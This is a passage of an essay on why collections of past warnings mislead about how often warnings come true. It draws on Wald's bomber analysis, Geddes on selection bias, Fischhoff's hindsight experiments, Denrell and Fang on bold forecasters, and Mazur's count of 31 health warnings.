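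Bacon then applied the story to astrology and prophetic dreams. He wrote that people notice when such a prediction comes true and overlook the failures, although failures are far more common. That would make a larger than b. But he also gave a more general cause, that people who have accepted a belief notice whatever agrees with it and dismiss the rest. If he is right, the direction of the error depends on what the person already believes. Someone who already thinks alarmists are fools will remember the false alarms, so Bacon's account explains the sceptic's list as well as the alarmist's.

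Nobody could tell from the temple how many sailors were missing, but a harbour master with a register of departures could have worked it out. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, solved a similar problem for military aircraft during the Second World War. In the popular version of the story, officers wanted to put armour where the returning bombers had the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to put it around the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

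In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for the origin of this story and found very little evidence for its best parts. A reader later sent him a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that confirmed the main point. The military had been inclined to protect the parts of planes with the most hits, but Wald saw that the planes that returned would have fewer hits on their vulnerable parts.

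The Center for Naval Analyses printed Wald's wartime memoranda long after his death as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). One of the examples shows what it takes to correct for missing cases. Of 400 planes that went into combat, 380 returned. Of these, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five. Nobody could examine the other 20. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought all of them down, so he could add them to the 60 that returned damaged, which made 80 planes with at least one hit.

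In the simplest version he also assumed that a plane had the same chance, q, of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken. He then imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane would have come home with all its hits. With real bullets, only a fraction q of the planes due to take one hit would return, a fraction q² of those due to take two, and so on. Dividing the number of returning planes in each group by the fraction that survived should therefore give back all 80:

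32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is a q of about 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing a plane down. Wald could also estimate that about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down at the first hit and about 5 at the second.

The same division works for warnings. If people remember 18 vindicated warnings and 9 false alarms, and a is 0.9 and b is 0.05, then there must have been 18/0.9 = 20 true warnings and 9/0.05 = 180 false ones. But Wald could find q only because he knew that 400 planes had set out. If he had known only that 380 came back, he couldn't have told whether 20 or 2,000 were missing. People who compile lists of warnings usually don't know how many warnings were made in total.

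In another memorandum, Wald used invented data to work out which parts of a plane were weakest. The engines made up about 25 percent of the area exposed to fire from straight ahead, but they had taken only 14 percent of the 20-millimetre cannon hits on the planes that came back. He calculated from this shortfall and the overall losses that a cannon hit on the engine had a 53 percent chance of destroying the plane. He added that such results could guide the placing of armour, so he was closer to giving advice than Casselman's account suggests. Wald could learn from the shortfall because he had an independent estimate of where the hits should have been. Likewise, the absence of false alarms from a list is informative only if the reader has some idea of how many there should be.

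### Ten cases for each side

Two advocates could each draw ten examples for a speech from the same 200 warnings. One could choose ten of the 20 that came true and argue that ignoring warnings is dangerous, while the other could choose ten of the 180 false ones and argue that there will always be alarmists. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either speech, because every example is genuine.

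The advocates could have given the same two speeches if 190 of the warnings had been true and 10 false. With 200 warnings, ten examples on each side are compatible with any base rate from 5 to 95 percent. At most, the base rate affects how hard each advocate has to look for examples. If people remember only nine false alarms, the sceptic will have to search old newspapers for a tenth.

Such a list can still prove that some warnings come true, and a single case refutes the claim that warnings are always wrong. Bacon thought that a contrary instance should carry more weight than a favourable one in judging a general statement, and he is most clearly right in this situation. If a government wanted to abolish the office that investigates warnings on the grounds that no warning had ever led to anything, one good counterexample would be a complete reply.

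A list also gives a minimum count. Anyone who accepts the judgments in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume and in the 2004 edition of *Facts Versus Fears* knows of at least 14 true warnings and at least 27 false ones. Someone who also knows the total number of warnings can use these counts to put limits on the base rate, but the limits get wider as the number of unlisted warnings grows. If there were 200 warnings in all, at least 14 and at most 173 were true, so the base rate would be between 7 and 86.5 percent. If there were 2,000, it would be between 0.7 and 98.65 percent.

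### Examples from a search and examples from a draw

How much can be inferred about frequency from one example depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose somebody writes the 200 warnings on slips of paper and puts them in a hat, and a listener is unsure whether 10 percent or 50 percent of them came true. A speaker then presents one warning that came true.

If the speaker went through the slips until a true one turned up, the listener has learned nothing about which view is correct, because the search was certain to succeed whether the hat held 20 true slips or 100. But if the speaker drew one slip without looking, the result helps the listener judge between the two views. The chance of drawing a true warning is 10 percent on the lower figure and 50 percent on the higher, so a true slip is five times as probable if the higher figure is right.

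Many examples in real arguments are the first that came to mind, not the result of a search or a blind draw. They are roughly a random draw from the warnings the speaker remembers, so the formula also gives their value. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.05, a remembered warning has a 67 percent chance of being true if the base rate is 10 percent, and a 95 percent chance if it is 50 percent.

| How the speaker found a true warning | Chance of a true one if 10% are true | Chance of a true one if 50% are true | Ratio | Listener's belief in the 50% view afterwards |
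|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched until one turned up | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Named the first that came to mind | 67% | 95% | 1.4 | 59% |
| Drew one at random | 10% | 50% | 5 | 83% |

The difference grows quickly with the number of examples. Ten true warnings found by searching don't help the listener choose between the two views, because both imply that there are at least ten to find. If the speaker instead drew ten slips at random, returning each to the hat before the next draw, and all ten warnings had come true, that result would be nearly ten million times as probable on the higher view as on the lower. Either method could produce the same ten slips, so the listener has to know which one the speaker used, but speakers rarely explain how they chose their examples.

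Random examples also have limits, as Scott Alexander noted of the coffee panic. A single random example helps distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 50 percent, but is almost no help in distinguishing 50 percent from 60.

A search can also provide evidence about the base rate if the searcher reports how many slips they read. Finding a true warning takes ten draws on average when 10 percent of the slips are true, but only two when half are. If someone looking for ten vindicated warnings read all 200 slips and found only three, that failed search would still show that the base rate was 1.5 percent. A published list normally includes the vindicated warnings but omits the number of cases the compiler read and discarded.

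### Features that vindicated warnings share

People also search lists of past warnings for signs that would help them recognise the next true one. This doesn't require a base rate, but selection on the outcome makes it unreliable too. The best-known explanation comes from political science, where *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) examined what happens when researchers try to explain an outcome by studying only the countries where it occurred.

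Her simplest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments had kept tight control over workers and trade unions during the years of fastest growth. Several scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow, and they had plausible reasons. Some said that it attracted foreign investors, and others that export-led growth needed cheap, disciplined workers.

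Geddes pointed out that nobody had checked whether slow-growing countries controlled labour just as tightly. She took the developing countries for which the World Bank had data and left out communist countries, to which the theory did not apply, and those where something else was likely to dominate growth, such as oil wealth or a long civil war. She used US government human rights reports to score control of labour in each remaining country from 1, where unions organised freely and strikes were legal and fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or fully controlled by the government, or violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

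The connection disappeared. Differences in repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, so the five successful countries were not evidence for the theory. Geddes did not claim to have refuted it. Her scores were rough, and she accepted that a relationship might reappear once researchers took other causes of growth into account.

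Suppose that an advocate examines the 20 true warnings among the 200 and finds that an industry had denied the danger in 18 of them. Denial would be evidence that a warning is true only if industries denied true warnings more often than false alarms. If industries had also denied the danger in 162 of the 180 false alarms, the rate of denial would be 90 percent in both groups, and a denial would not help anyone judge whether a new warning is true. Companies have a motive to deny a danger whether or not it exists. The "hallmarks" of unfounded scares that the American Council on Science and Health drew from its own list have the same weakness, because they may be just as common among true warnings.

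Geddes also showed that researchers can select on the outcome without meaning to. When she looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. A specialist on the region might have chosen those countries only because he knew them well. But average growth in East Asia was 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing high growth. A compiler of warnings who began with substances that governments have since banned would make a similar mistake. Governments mostly ban things they have come to consider harmful, so the list would consist largely of vindicated warnings even if the compiler never checked how any of them turned out.

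### When choosing cases by their outcome is reasonable

A historian could object that this misses the purpose of many case studies. Someone who wants to know why Britain took a hundred years to ban white asbestos after a factory inspector reported the danger needs to read the asbestos files, not a random sample of warnings. Plane crash investigators likewise study the planes that crashed, and people don't usually accuse them of bias for leaving out the flights that landed safely.

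This objection is correct, and Geddes grants most of it. She calls studies of this kind ideal for digging into the details of how something comes about, and says they suggest possible causes and turn up cases that existing theories can't explain. But she says they cannot test the theories they suggest. The delay over asbestos happened regardless of how many false alarms have been forgotten, and an investigator can learn from it where a warning stalled and who had the power to act on it.

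Explaining why the warning stalled is harder. "The government delayed because the industry denied the danger" describes a single case, but it implies that the government would have acted sooner without the denial. The files may contain a note in which a minister says so. If they don't, the natural check is to look at other cases, including some in which the industry denied the danger but the government acted promptly. A collection of neglected warnings is unlikely to include cases of prompt action. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, discusses why researchers who study a few cases in depth should worry about this bias even if they don't care whether their findings apply more widely.

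Choosing cases by their outcome is also the right way to measure one kind of frequency, the share of disasters that somebody had warned of. The researcher only has to choose the disasters without regard to whether there was a warning.

Geddes also re-examined the sociologist Theda Skocpol's comparison of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol had concluded that pressure from foreign powers, especially defeat in war or the threat of invasion, had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes started from the possible cause instead of the outcome and asked how often such pressure leads to revolution. She looked at Latin American countries whose landowners and peasant villages resembled those in Skocpol's theory, and counted the times when one of them had lost a war and had also suffered invasion or lost territory. She found eight such defeats, and only one, Bolivia's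 in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. She had not chosen the countries at random, and she regarded the test as imperfect. But even if every revolution had followed a foreign threat, a government that had just lost a war would have been wrong to conclude that revolution was probable.

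## What hindsight does to the warning and to the person who gave it

Even a compiler who had every past warning on file, including the forgotten ones, would read them knowing what happened next. That knowledge makes a warning that came true look clearer than it did at the time. It also makes the person who gave it look wiser, and people often turn to someone who was right once for advice about the next danger.

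### How much a known outcome changes the reading

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One described the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war in the plains.

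One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. The table shows the average answers from one set of 100 students.

| Outcome | Probability given by students told no outcome | Probability given by students told that this outcome happened |
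|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such trials with four events, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the effect appeared for both true and false reports. A report roughly doubled the odds students gave an outcome, and it had the most effect on outcomes that had seemed improbable, as many of the disasters in lists of ignored warnings had.

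The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from one to seven. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Everyone read the same sentence, but in one trial students told of a British victory found this fact more relevant, rating it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.3 among those who knew no outcome and 4.1 among those told of a Gurkha victory.

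A second experiment tested whether people can set the outcome aside. Fischhoff told 80 other students what had supposedly happened and asked them to answer as if they did not know. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of others who had not learned the outcome, and the average error was 8.7 points. The differences between these figures and the original 10.8 could have been due to chance. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they had asked people how probable various events were. Afterwards, if the same people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had.

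Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear average effect of 0.6 of a standard deviation among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 of a standard deviation when they pooled all their comparisons. A register of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures, although the two failures are so alike in design and wording that they may come from the same project. Across the wider range of experiments published by 1991, the average effect was real but small. The size of the bias seems to vary a good deal with the event and the people, so nobody should subtract a fixed 10.8 points from every judgment about the past.

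Fischhoff also accepted that it can be reasonable to change one's mind after an event. Someone who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, can reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of a Gurkha victory after learning that the Gurkhas won a fifth war. The same is true of warnings. If a chemist predicts from a theory that a solvent will damage the liver, and it does, the theory deserves more trust than before. But it is a mistake to suppose that officials who read the chemist's letter ten years earlier had that evidence too.

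### The signals that pointed elsewhere

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. American intelligence had broken Japan's diplomatic code and had plenty of signs that war was near. In one intercepted message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, which it divided into five areas. To a reader today, that message looks like planning for an air raid. But Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and other signs pointed to an attack in South-East Asia or on the Soviet Union. The signs pointing to South-East Asia were correct, because Japan attacked there too.

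Wohlstetter called the useful pieces of information signals and the irrelevant or contradictory ones noise. Nobody could reliably tell them apart until after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The officers had a much larger file than someone who later compiles only the messages about Pearl Harbor. Every item in that person's file is a warning, so they will wonder how the officers could have been so slow.

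The same thing can happen when someone looks for the earliest warning about a chemical. The European Environment Agency's instruction to date the first credible early warning was sensible for a history, but an author who knows that the chemical was harmful will find the first warning more credible than a reader of the time could have. To judge its credibility fairly, the author would need to see the other letters and reports that reached the same officials that year, including those about substances that proved safe. Later accounts may not help, because they tend to make an event look more foreseeable than accounts written before it do. Wikipedia articles show this tendency too, and it seems particularly strong for disasters.

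Wohlstetter concluded that governments have to accept uncertainty and make plans that can work without a clear warning. The political scientist Richard Betts went further in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. He argued that the usual response to a missed warning is to reorganise the agencies that missed it, and that each such reform has a drawback. If analysts pass on more warnings, leaders will miss fewer attacks but receive more false alarms, and after enough of those they will stop paying attention. If an agency appoints somebody to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues may come to treat the objections as a ritual. Betts also thought that leaders who already had the relevant information were at fault more often than the people who collected it.

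His argument helps correct histories that portray everyone but the hero as a fool. It does not excuse every failure, since some officials ignored evidence that was clear at the time. To tell these failures from excusable ones, one has to know how often similar evidence had come to nothing, and the file on a single disaster does not contain that.

Hindsight affects people who reassured the public as well as those who warned it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The country's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. An expert who fears such a trial has a reason to warn of an earthquake after every tremor. The expert will then appear to have predicted the next earthquake, though many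 of the warnings will have been false alarms.

### How a vague warning becomes exact

Many warnings use "could" or "might" instead of giving a probability, and readers understand these words very differently. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper on scoring political predictions, notes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, depending on the context. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has checked tens of thousands of expert predictions, told the Freakonomics podcast that the meanings people attach to "could" range from 1 to 60 percent.

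Suppose an engineer writes to a city council that a dam "could fail in a severe flood". A councillor takes this to mean a chance of about one in fifty and votes to spend the money on a school instead. If the dam fails, people will quote the letter as a prediction that it would. If it holds for thirty years, the engineer can truthfully say they only called failure possible, and most people will have forgotten the letter. Neither outcome proves the wording wrong, though a failure could make it famous for being right. A compiler who counts such letters will therefore find vindicated warnings and hardly any false alarms, the same distortion that unequal memory produced in the earlier formula.

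Vagueness about the event works the same way. A warning that "the financial system is fragile" would fit a run on a bank, a stock market crash or a government default, and after any of these a reader will remember it as a warning about that event. Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts did not have this problem because each covered a stated district and period.

A vague warning can still be honest and useful. The engineer may not have enough evidence to give a number, only to say that the dam "could fail". The council can then ask what a failure would look like, how soon it might happen and what would show that the dam was sound. But if nobody asked those questions at the time, a historian cannot answer them later without relying on the outcome.

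### A search for living Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House national security officials, tried to derive a method from past warnings in *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee the future but nobody believed her. Clarke had some experience of this himself, having pressed the US government to act against al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks.

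In the first half of *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy start with disasters, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the 2008 financial crisis, and look for an expert who foresaw each one. They turn what the cases had in common into a set of questions about the warning, the person who gave it, the officials who had to act and the critics. For example, they ask whether the person is a proven expert who argues from data, and whether officials are dismissing the danger because nothing like it has happened before. In the second half, they apply the questions to people whose warnings were still unresolved in 2017, including James Hansen on rising seas, Jennifer Doudna on gene editing and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI.

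Clarke and Eddy are right to ask about more than a person's fame, and several of their questions would be sensible to ask anyone who gives a warning. But the first half of their book selects cases by their outcome, as the studies of fast-growing countries did. It lacks a comparison group of experts with equally good credentials and data whom officials also dismissed, but whose predicted disasters never happened.

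How useful a trait is for judging a new warning depends on how common it is among people who gave false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of warnings are true and that everyone who gave a true warning had a certain trait, such as arguing from data. If 80 percent of those who gave false alarms also had it, finding the trait in a new person raises the probability that the warning is true from 10 percent to only 12 percent. If 5 percent of them had it, the probability rises to 69 percent. The disasters in the first half of the book are compatible with either result.

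Hindsight is a further difficulty because many of the traits call for judgment. A person who rejects the consensus and will not drop the subject may seem obsessive before a disaster but independent and responsible after it. Fischhoff's students changed their view of a sentence about British officers once they had read who won, and an author who knows that the levees broke could easily do the same with a description of someone's character. It would be fairer to remove the names and outcomes from the files on both true and false warnings and ask outsiders to score the traits.

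A book of warnings that came true may mislead even readers who know how the warnings were chosen. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect when they showed people examples of successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. Participants then bet on a new company. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their bets.

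The second half of the book is better evidence than the first in one respect, because Clarke and Eddy chose its subjects before anyone knew whether their warnings would come true. One subject was the journalist Laurie Garrett, who had warned of pandemics, and Covid-19 arrived less than three years after the book was published. Researchers could test the method by following up all the subjects, but few of the warnings have a deadline. Pandemics also recur often enough that a warning of one would probably have come true eventually, whoever gave it.

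### Meredith Whitney's two calls

For the financial crisis, Clarke and Eddy chose Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst. She is a good test case because she later gave a second warning that became just as well known.

On 31 October 2007 Whitney, then at the investment bank CIBC World Markets, wrote that Citigroup was short of capital and would probably have to cut its dividend. Citigroup's shares fell sharply the next day, its chief executive resigned within the week, and it cut the dividend in January 2008. The warning was fairly precise, since it named a company and a particular event. It covered only one bank's finances, but once the worldwide crisis had come, people easily read it as a prediction of that crisis.

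In December 2010 Whitney said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults on municipal bonds, the debts of cities and other local authorities. She put the total at hundreds of billions of dollars and said people should start to worry within twelve months. Many investors took this as a forecast for 2011 and sold their bonds. Defaults that year came to a few billion dollars.

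The second warning was a false alarm when judged by the amount of the defaults. Her defenders can partly defend the timing, since she had not quite said that all the defaults would come within the year. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013 with debts of about 18 billion dollars, and someone who remembered her warning as "some American cities are in worse trouble than investors think" could count it as vindicated. The second warning would then have gained credit from vagueness, just as the first did from the crisis.

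Two calls are too few to measure anyone's skill, but Whitney's record shows how much the starting point matters. She will look like a prophet to a compiler who starts with the crisis of 2008 and an alarmist to one who starts with the scares of 2010. Her record also raises the question of how much attention the second warning deserved because of the first.

### Why the bold forecaster collects most of the hits

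Bacon thought that people overlook failed predictions, and Steven Levitt, the economist who co-founded Freakonomics, adds another reason. A person whose wild prediction came true has a strong incentive to keep mentioning it, while nobody gains much from reminding the public of the other 118 that did not. He gives the example of his mother, who predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two.

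Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts. One is cautious and rarely predicts extreme events, such as crashes, while the other is bold and often predicts them.

| | Extreme calls | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Bold forecaster | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Both together | 210 | 25 | 185 | 12% |

An extreme call by the cautious forecaster is five times as likely to be right as one by the bold forecaster, yet the bold forecaster made 20 of the 25 correct extreme calls. If a television producer waits for a crash and then invites somebody who predicted it, the guest will be the bold forecaster four times out of five, and that forecaster's next extreme call has a 10 percent chance of being right.

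The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this result from a formal model of forecasting and compare it with two laboratory experiments and economists' published forecasts. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, NYU Stern, extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who takes account of all the available information seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a striking piece of news predict extreme outcomes more often, and are therefore right about them more often.

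A small model with invented numbers shows why this happens even if neither forecaster knows more than the other:

1. An outcome x, such as next year's inflation compared with its usual level, varies around zero in a bell curve with a variance of 1. Call it extreme if it is above 2, which happens in about 2.3 percent of years.
2. Both forecasters see the same signal, s = x + e. Here e is an error that also averages zero and has a variance of 1.
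3. Half the variation in the signal is therefore error, and the best forecast is s/2. A careful forecaster uses that figure. An overreacting forecaster takes the signal at face value and forecasts s.
4. The careful forecaster predicts an extreme outcome only when s is above 4, while the other does so whenever s is above 2.

Over 10,000 such forecasts, the careful forecaster would make about 23 extreme calls and be right about 14 times. The overreacting forecaster would make about 786 and be right about 145 times, which is 91 percent of all the correct extreme calls. The additional hits come entirely from predicting extremes more readily. The overreacting forecaster's average squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, would be twice as large (1 against 0.5).

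*Predicting the Next Big Thing* reports that both laboratory experiments were consistent with the model. In the Harvard Business Review interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) connected wild predictions in the laboratory with personality. The article's summary of the experiments adds that the participants who made wild but successful bets were the worst predictors on average, but other people remembered them for their hits.

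### The Wall Street Journal forecasts

For evidence from outside the laboratory, Denrell and Fang used seven consecutive Wall Street Journal surveys. Every six months, the newspaper asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the average forecast. They could then calculate how often each economist had made an extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme.

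Economists who did well on this measure were less accurate overall. The correlation between the measure and an economist's average error was 0.53, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. According to Denrell, that analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

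Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last of these surveys. Sohn was one of the few who predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited an intuition from visiting a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Daily Speculations, a blog about financial markets, published a hostile review of the study. The reviewer objected that the data covered only the three years from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and were old by the time the paper came out. He had worked on forecasting himself but had never seen the measure before. He also thought chance would produce the same result, because someone who often makes forecasts far from the average will usually have large errors.

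The complaint about the period is fair. Seven surveys from three fairly calm years contain few extreme events, and many of the economists' hits and errors must have come from the same few surprises. The last objection is weaker than it looks, because straying from the average forecast produces large errors only if the average is usually closer to the truth. If the bold economists had possessed real insight, their unusual forecasts would have reduced their errors, and the correlation could have been negative. The data are consistent with their having no such insight, but a correlation of 0.53 leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in accuracy unexplained, so some economists who made correct extreme calls may well have been good forecasters.

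### What the hit adds to the call

Denrell puts his conclusion more strongly than the model requires when he says in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". The example of the two forecasters shows that whether such predictions signal competence depends on the comparison.

If a listener knows only that someone made an extreme call, the probability that it came from the bold forecaster is 95 percent, because that forecaster made 200 of the 210 extreme calls. The probability falls to 80 percent if the call turns out to be right and rises to 97 percent if it turns out to be wrong. A single success therefore counts slightly in the forecaster's favour, but it doesn't fully offset the evidence against the forecaster from having made an extreme call at all.

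If two people each predicted a catastrophe and only one was right, it is reasonable to prefer the one who was right. But it would be a mistake to automatically prefer that person to a colleague who looked at the same evidence and predicted nothing unusual. The example also fits Denrell's remark that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke. If a listener knows only two of a forecaster's predictions, both extreme and both correct, the odds are 16 to 1 that the forecaster is the bold one.

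These conclusions are about accuracy averaged over all forecasts, but people who want protection from disasters have a different aim. Tetlock found that a rule that always predicted no change was slightly more accurate than most of his political experts, yet it gives no warning, like a constant forecast of "no tornado".

The bold forecaster may be more useful than the cautious one if preparation is cheap. Suppose a city prepares every time its chosen forecaster makes an extreme call, and each round of preparation costs one million dollars. If the city follows the bold forecaster, it prepares 190 more times and is ready for 15 more disasters. The extra cost is worth paying if being ready saves more than about 13 million dollars per disaster, which it easily could for a hurricane. This assumes that the city keeps preparing after 180 false alarms, which Betts would doubt.

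It is also uncertain how far a result about interest rates and inflation applies to warnings about asbestos or a dam. An economist in the survey must give a forecast every six months and can make an extreme one by guessing high. Most people who give a public warning do it once or twice in a lifetime, about a subject they have studied for years, and nobody has 1,000 of their forecasts to count. Some also risk their jobs, which should discourage casual guessing more than a newspaper survey does.

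A forecaster's record matters most to listeners who cannot judge the reasons for a forecast. Sohn gave his reason, the sales of one maker of expensive jeans, and anyone can see that this is thin evidence about prices in the whole American economy, whatever his rank in earlier surveys. Yukinobu Okamura, the geologist whom Clarke and Eddy chose for Fukushima, also gave his. In 2009 he told a Japanese government panel that a huge tsunami had struck that coast in 869 and left sand far inland. The panel could have sent someone to check the sand without knowing whether Okamura had been right before.

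## Counts that start from a fixed list of warnings

One way to guard against selective memory and hindsight is to fix the list of warnings before looking up the outcomes. Few people have done this for public warnings, though some have come close. In a few fields, an official body or a group of experts routinely records warnings. The share of warnings that came true in these counts ranges from zero to almost 80 percent.

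### Thirty-one health warnings

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, made one of the few such counts in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He re-examined 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971 about the health effects of technologies, including fluoridated water, DDT, birth control pills, the sweetener cyclamate and nuclear weapons testing. A seminar notice from Resources for the Future, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), also lists thalidomide, asbestos, mercury, X-rays and the flavouring MSG. According to a review, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, in the publisher's magazine *Resources*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, which gives a base rate of 58 percent.

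Mazur took his cases from a 1977 casebook by Edward Lawless. Lawless's team started with more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and picked 45 for detailed study. The team wanted the 45 to be representative but did not follow any specific criteria closely. It left out transport accidents, industrial fires, mine disasters and other unsafe working conditions, along with almost everything involving government security.

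Because Lawless had already drawn up the list, Mazur could not add a case to suit his conclusion. Lawless also could not have known what scientists would discover after 1977. Mazur wanted old cases for that reason, and by the time he wrote, opinion on many of them had changed. But Lawless did know some of the outcomes. People had learned in the early 1960s that thalidomide caused birth defects, and a team choosing 45 episodes out of 200 might well prefer the ones that had ended in disaster. Mazur's count is therefore still exposed to selection on the outcome, though much less than the lists of scares and ignored warnings.

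The sample is also small, at 31 cases. If they were a random draw from a large number of similar warnings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of true ones would run from about 41 to 74 percent, so the count cannot establish whether most such warnings are true or false. The interval allows only for chance, and Lawless did not draw his cases at random. If all 200 of his episodes had been health warnings, with 18 known to be true and 13 known to be false, the share of true ones could have been anywhere from 9 to 93.5 percent.

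### How Mazur decided which warnings were true

Mazur knew his verdicts would be controversial. Opponents of a technology usually rate its risks higher than supporters do, and experts can legitimately disagree for decades. Some critics would say that choosing between their views is a matter of politics. Mazur answered that scientists do reach a consensus on many hazards, given enough time. They now agree that CFCs destroy ozone, for example, while research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia.

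*Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001), an article from the same project, applied this approach to one of the hardest cases. American health authorities began recommending in 1950 that towns add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, and opponents warned that it was a poison. Mazur noted that so many people had written to promote or discredit fluoridation that a researcher could find a report of almost any effect. He therefore set aside anecdotes and isolated results and relied mainly on a 1993 review by a subcommittee of the US National Research Council.

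The subcommittee considered more than 50 studies of fluoride and cancer in humans and found no credible evidence of a link. Opponents had publicised a comparison that found more cancer deaths in American cities with fluoridated water. The researchers had not adjusted properly for age, race and sex, and cities with older residents have more cancer deaths whether or not their water is fluoridated. The evidence on bones was less clear, with some studies finding a weak association between fluoride and hip fractures. Fluoride did mark some people's teeth, usually with faint white spots but occasionally with brown stains or pits.

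The verdict on fluoridation therefore depends on which warning one scores. The warning about cancer looks false. The warning about teeth was true, although experts disagree about whether moderate staining is a health effect or only cosmetic. Mazur also thought the authorities had been reckless to promote fluoridation so early, when they had only crude comparisons between communities and examinations of children who had drunk the water for three or four years. Even if the opponents were wrong about cancer, some of them had good reasons to object.

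Some of the evidence has changed since Mazur's book came out in 2004. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. That level is about twice what American authorities now recommend, but well below the limit of 4 milligrams that the 1993 subcommittee had accepted as an interim standard. The programme did not have enough data to judge the recommended level. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans.

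Changing a few verdicts would leave the base rate inside the interval that chance alone allows. If three of the 18 true warnings turned out to be false, the rate would fall to 48 percent, and if three of the 13 false alarms turned out to be true, it would rise to 68 percent.

### Signs that distinguished the true warnings

Unlike the American Council on Science and Health's list of scares, Mazur's list contains both true warnings and false alarms, so he could look for features that distinguish them.

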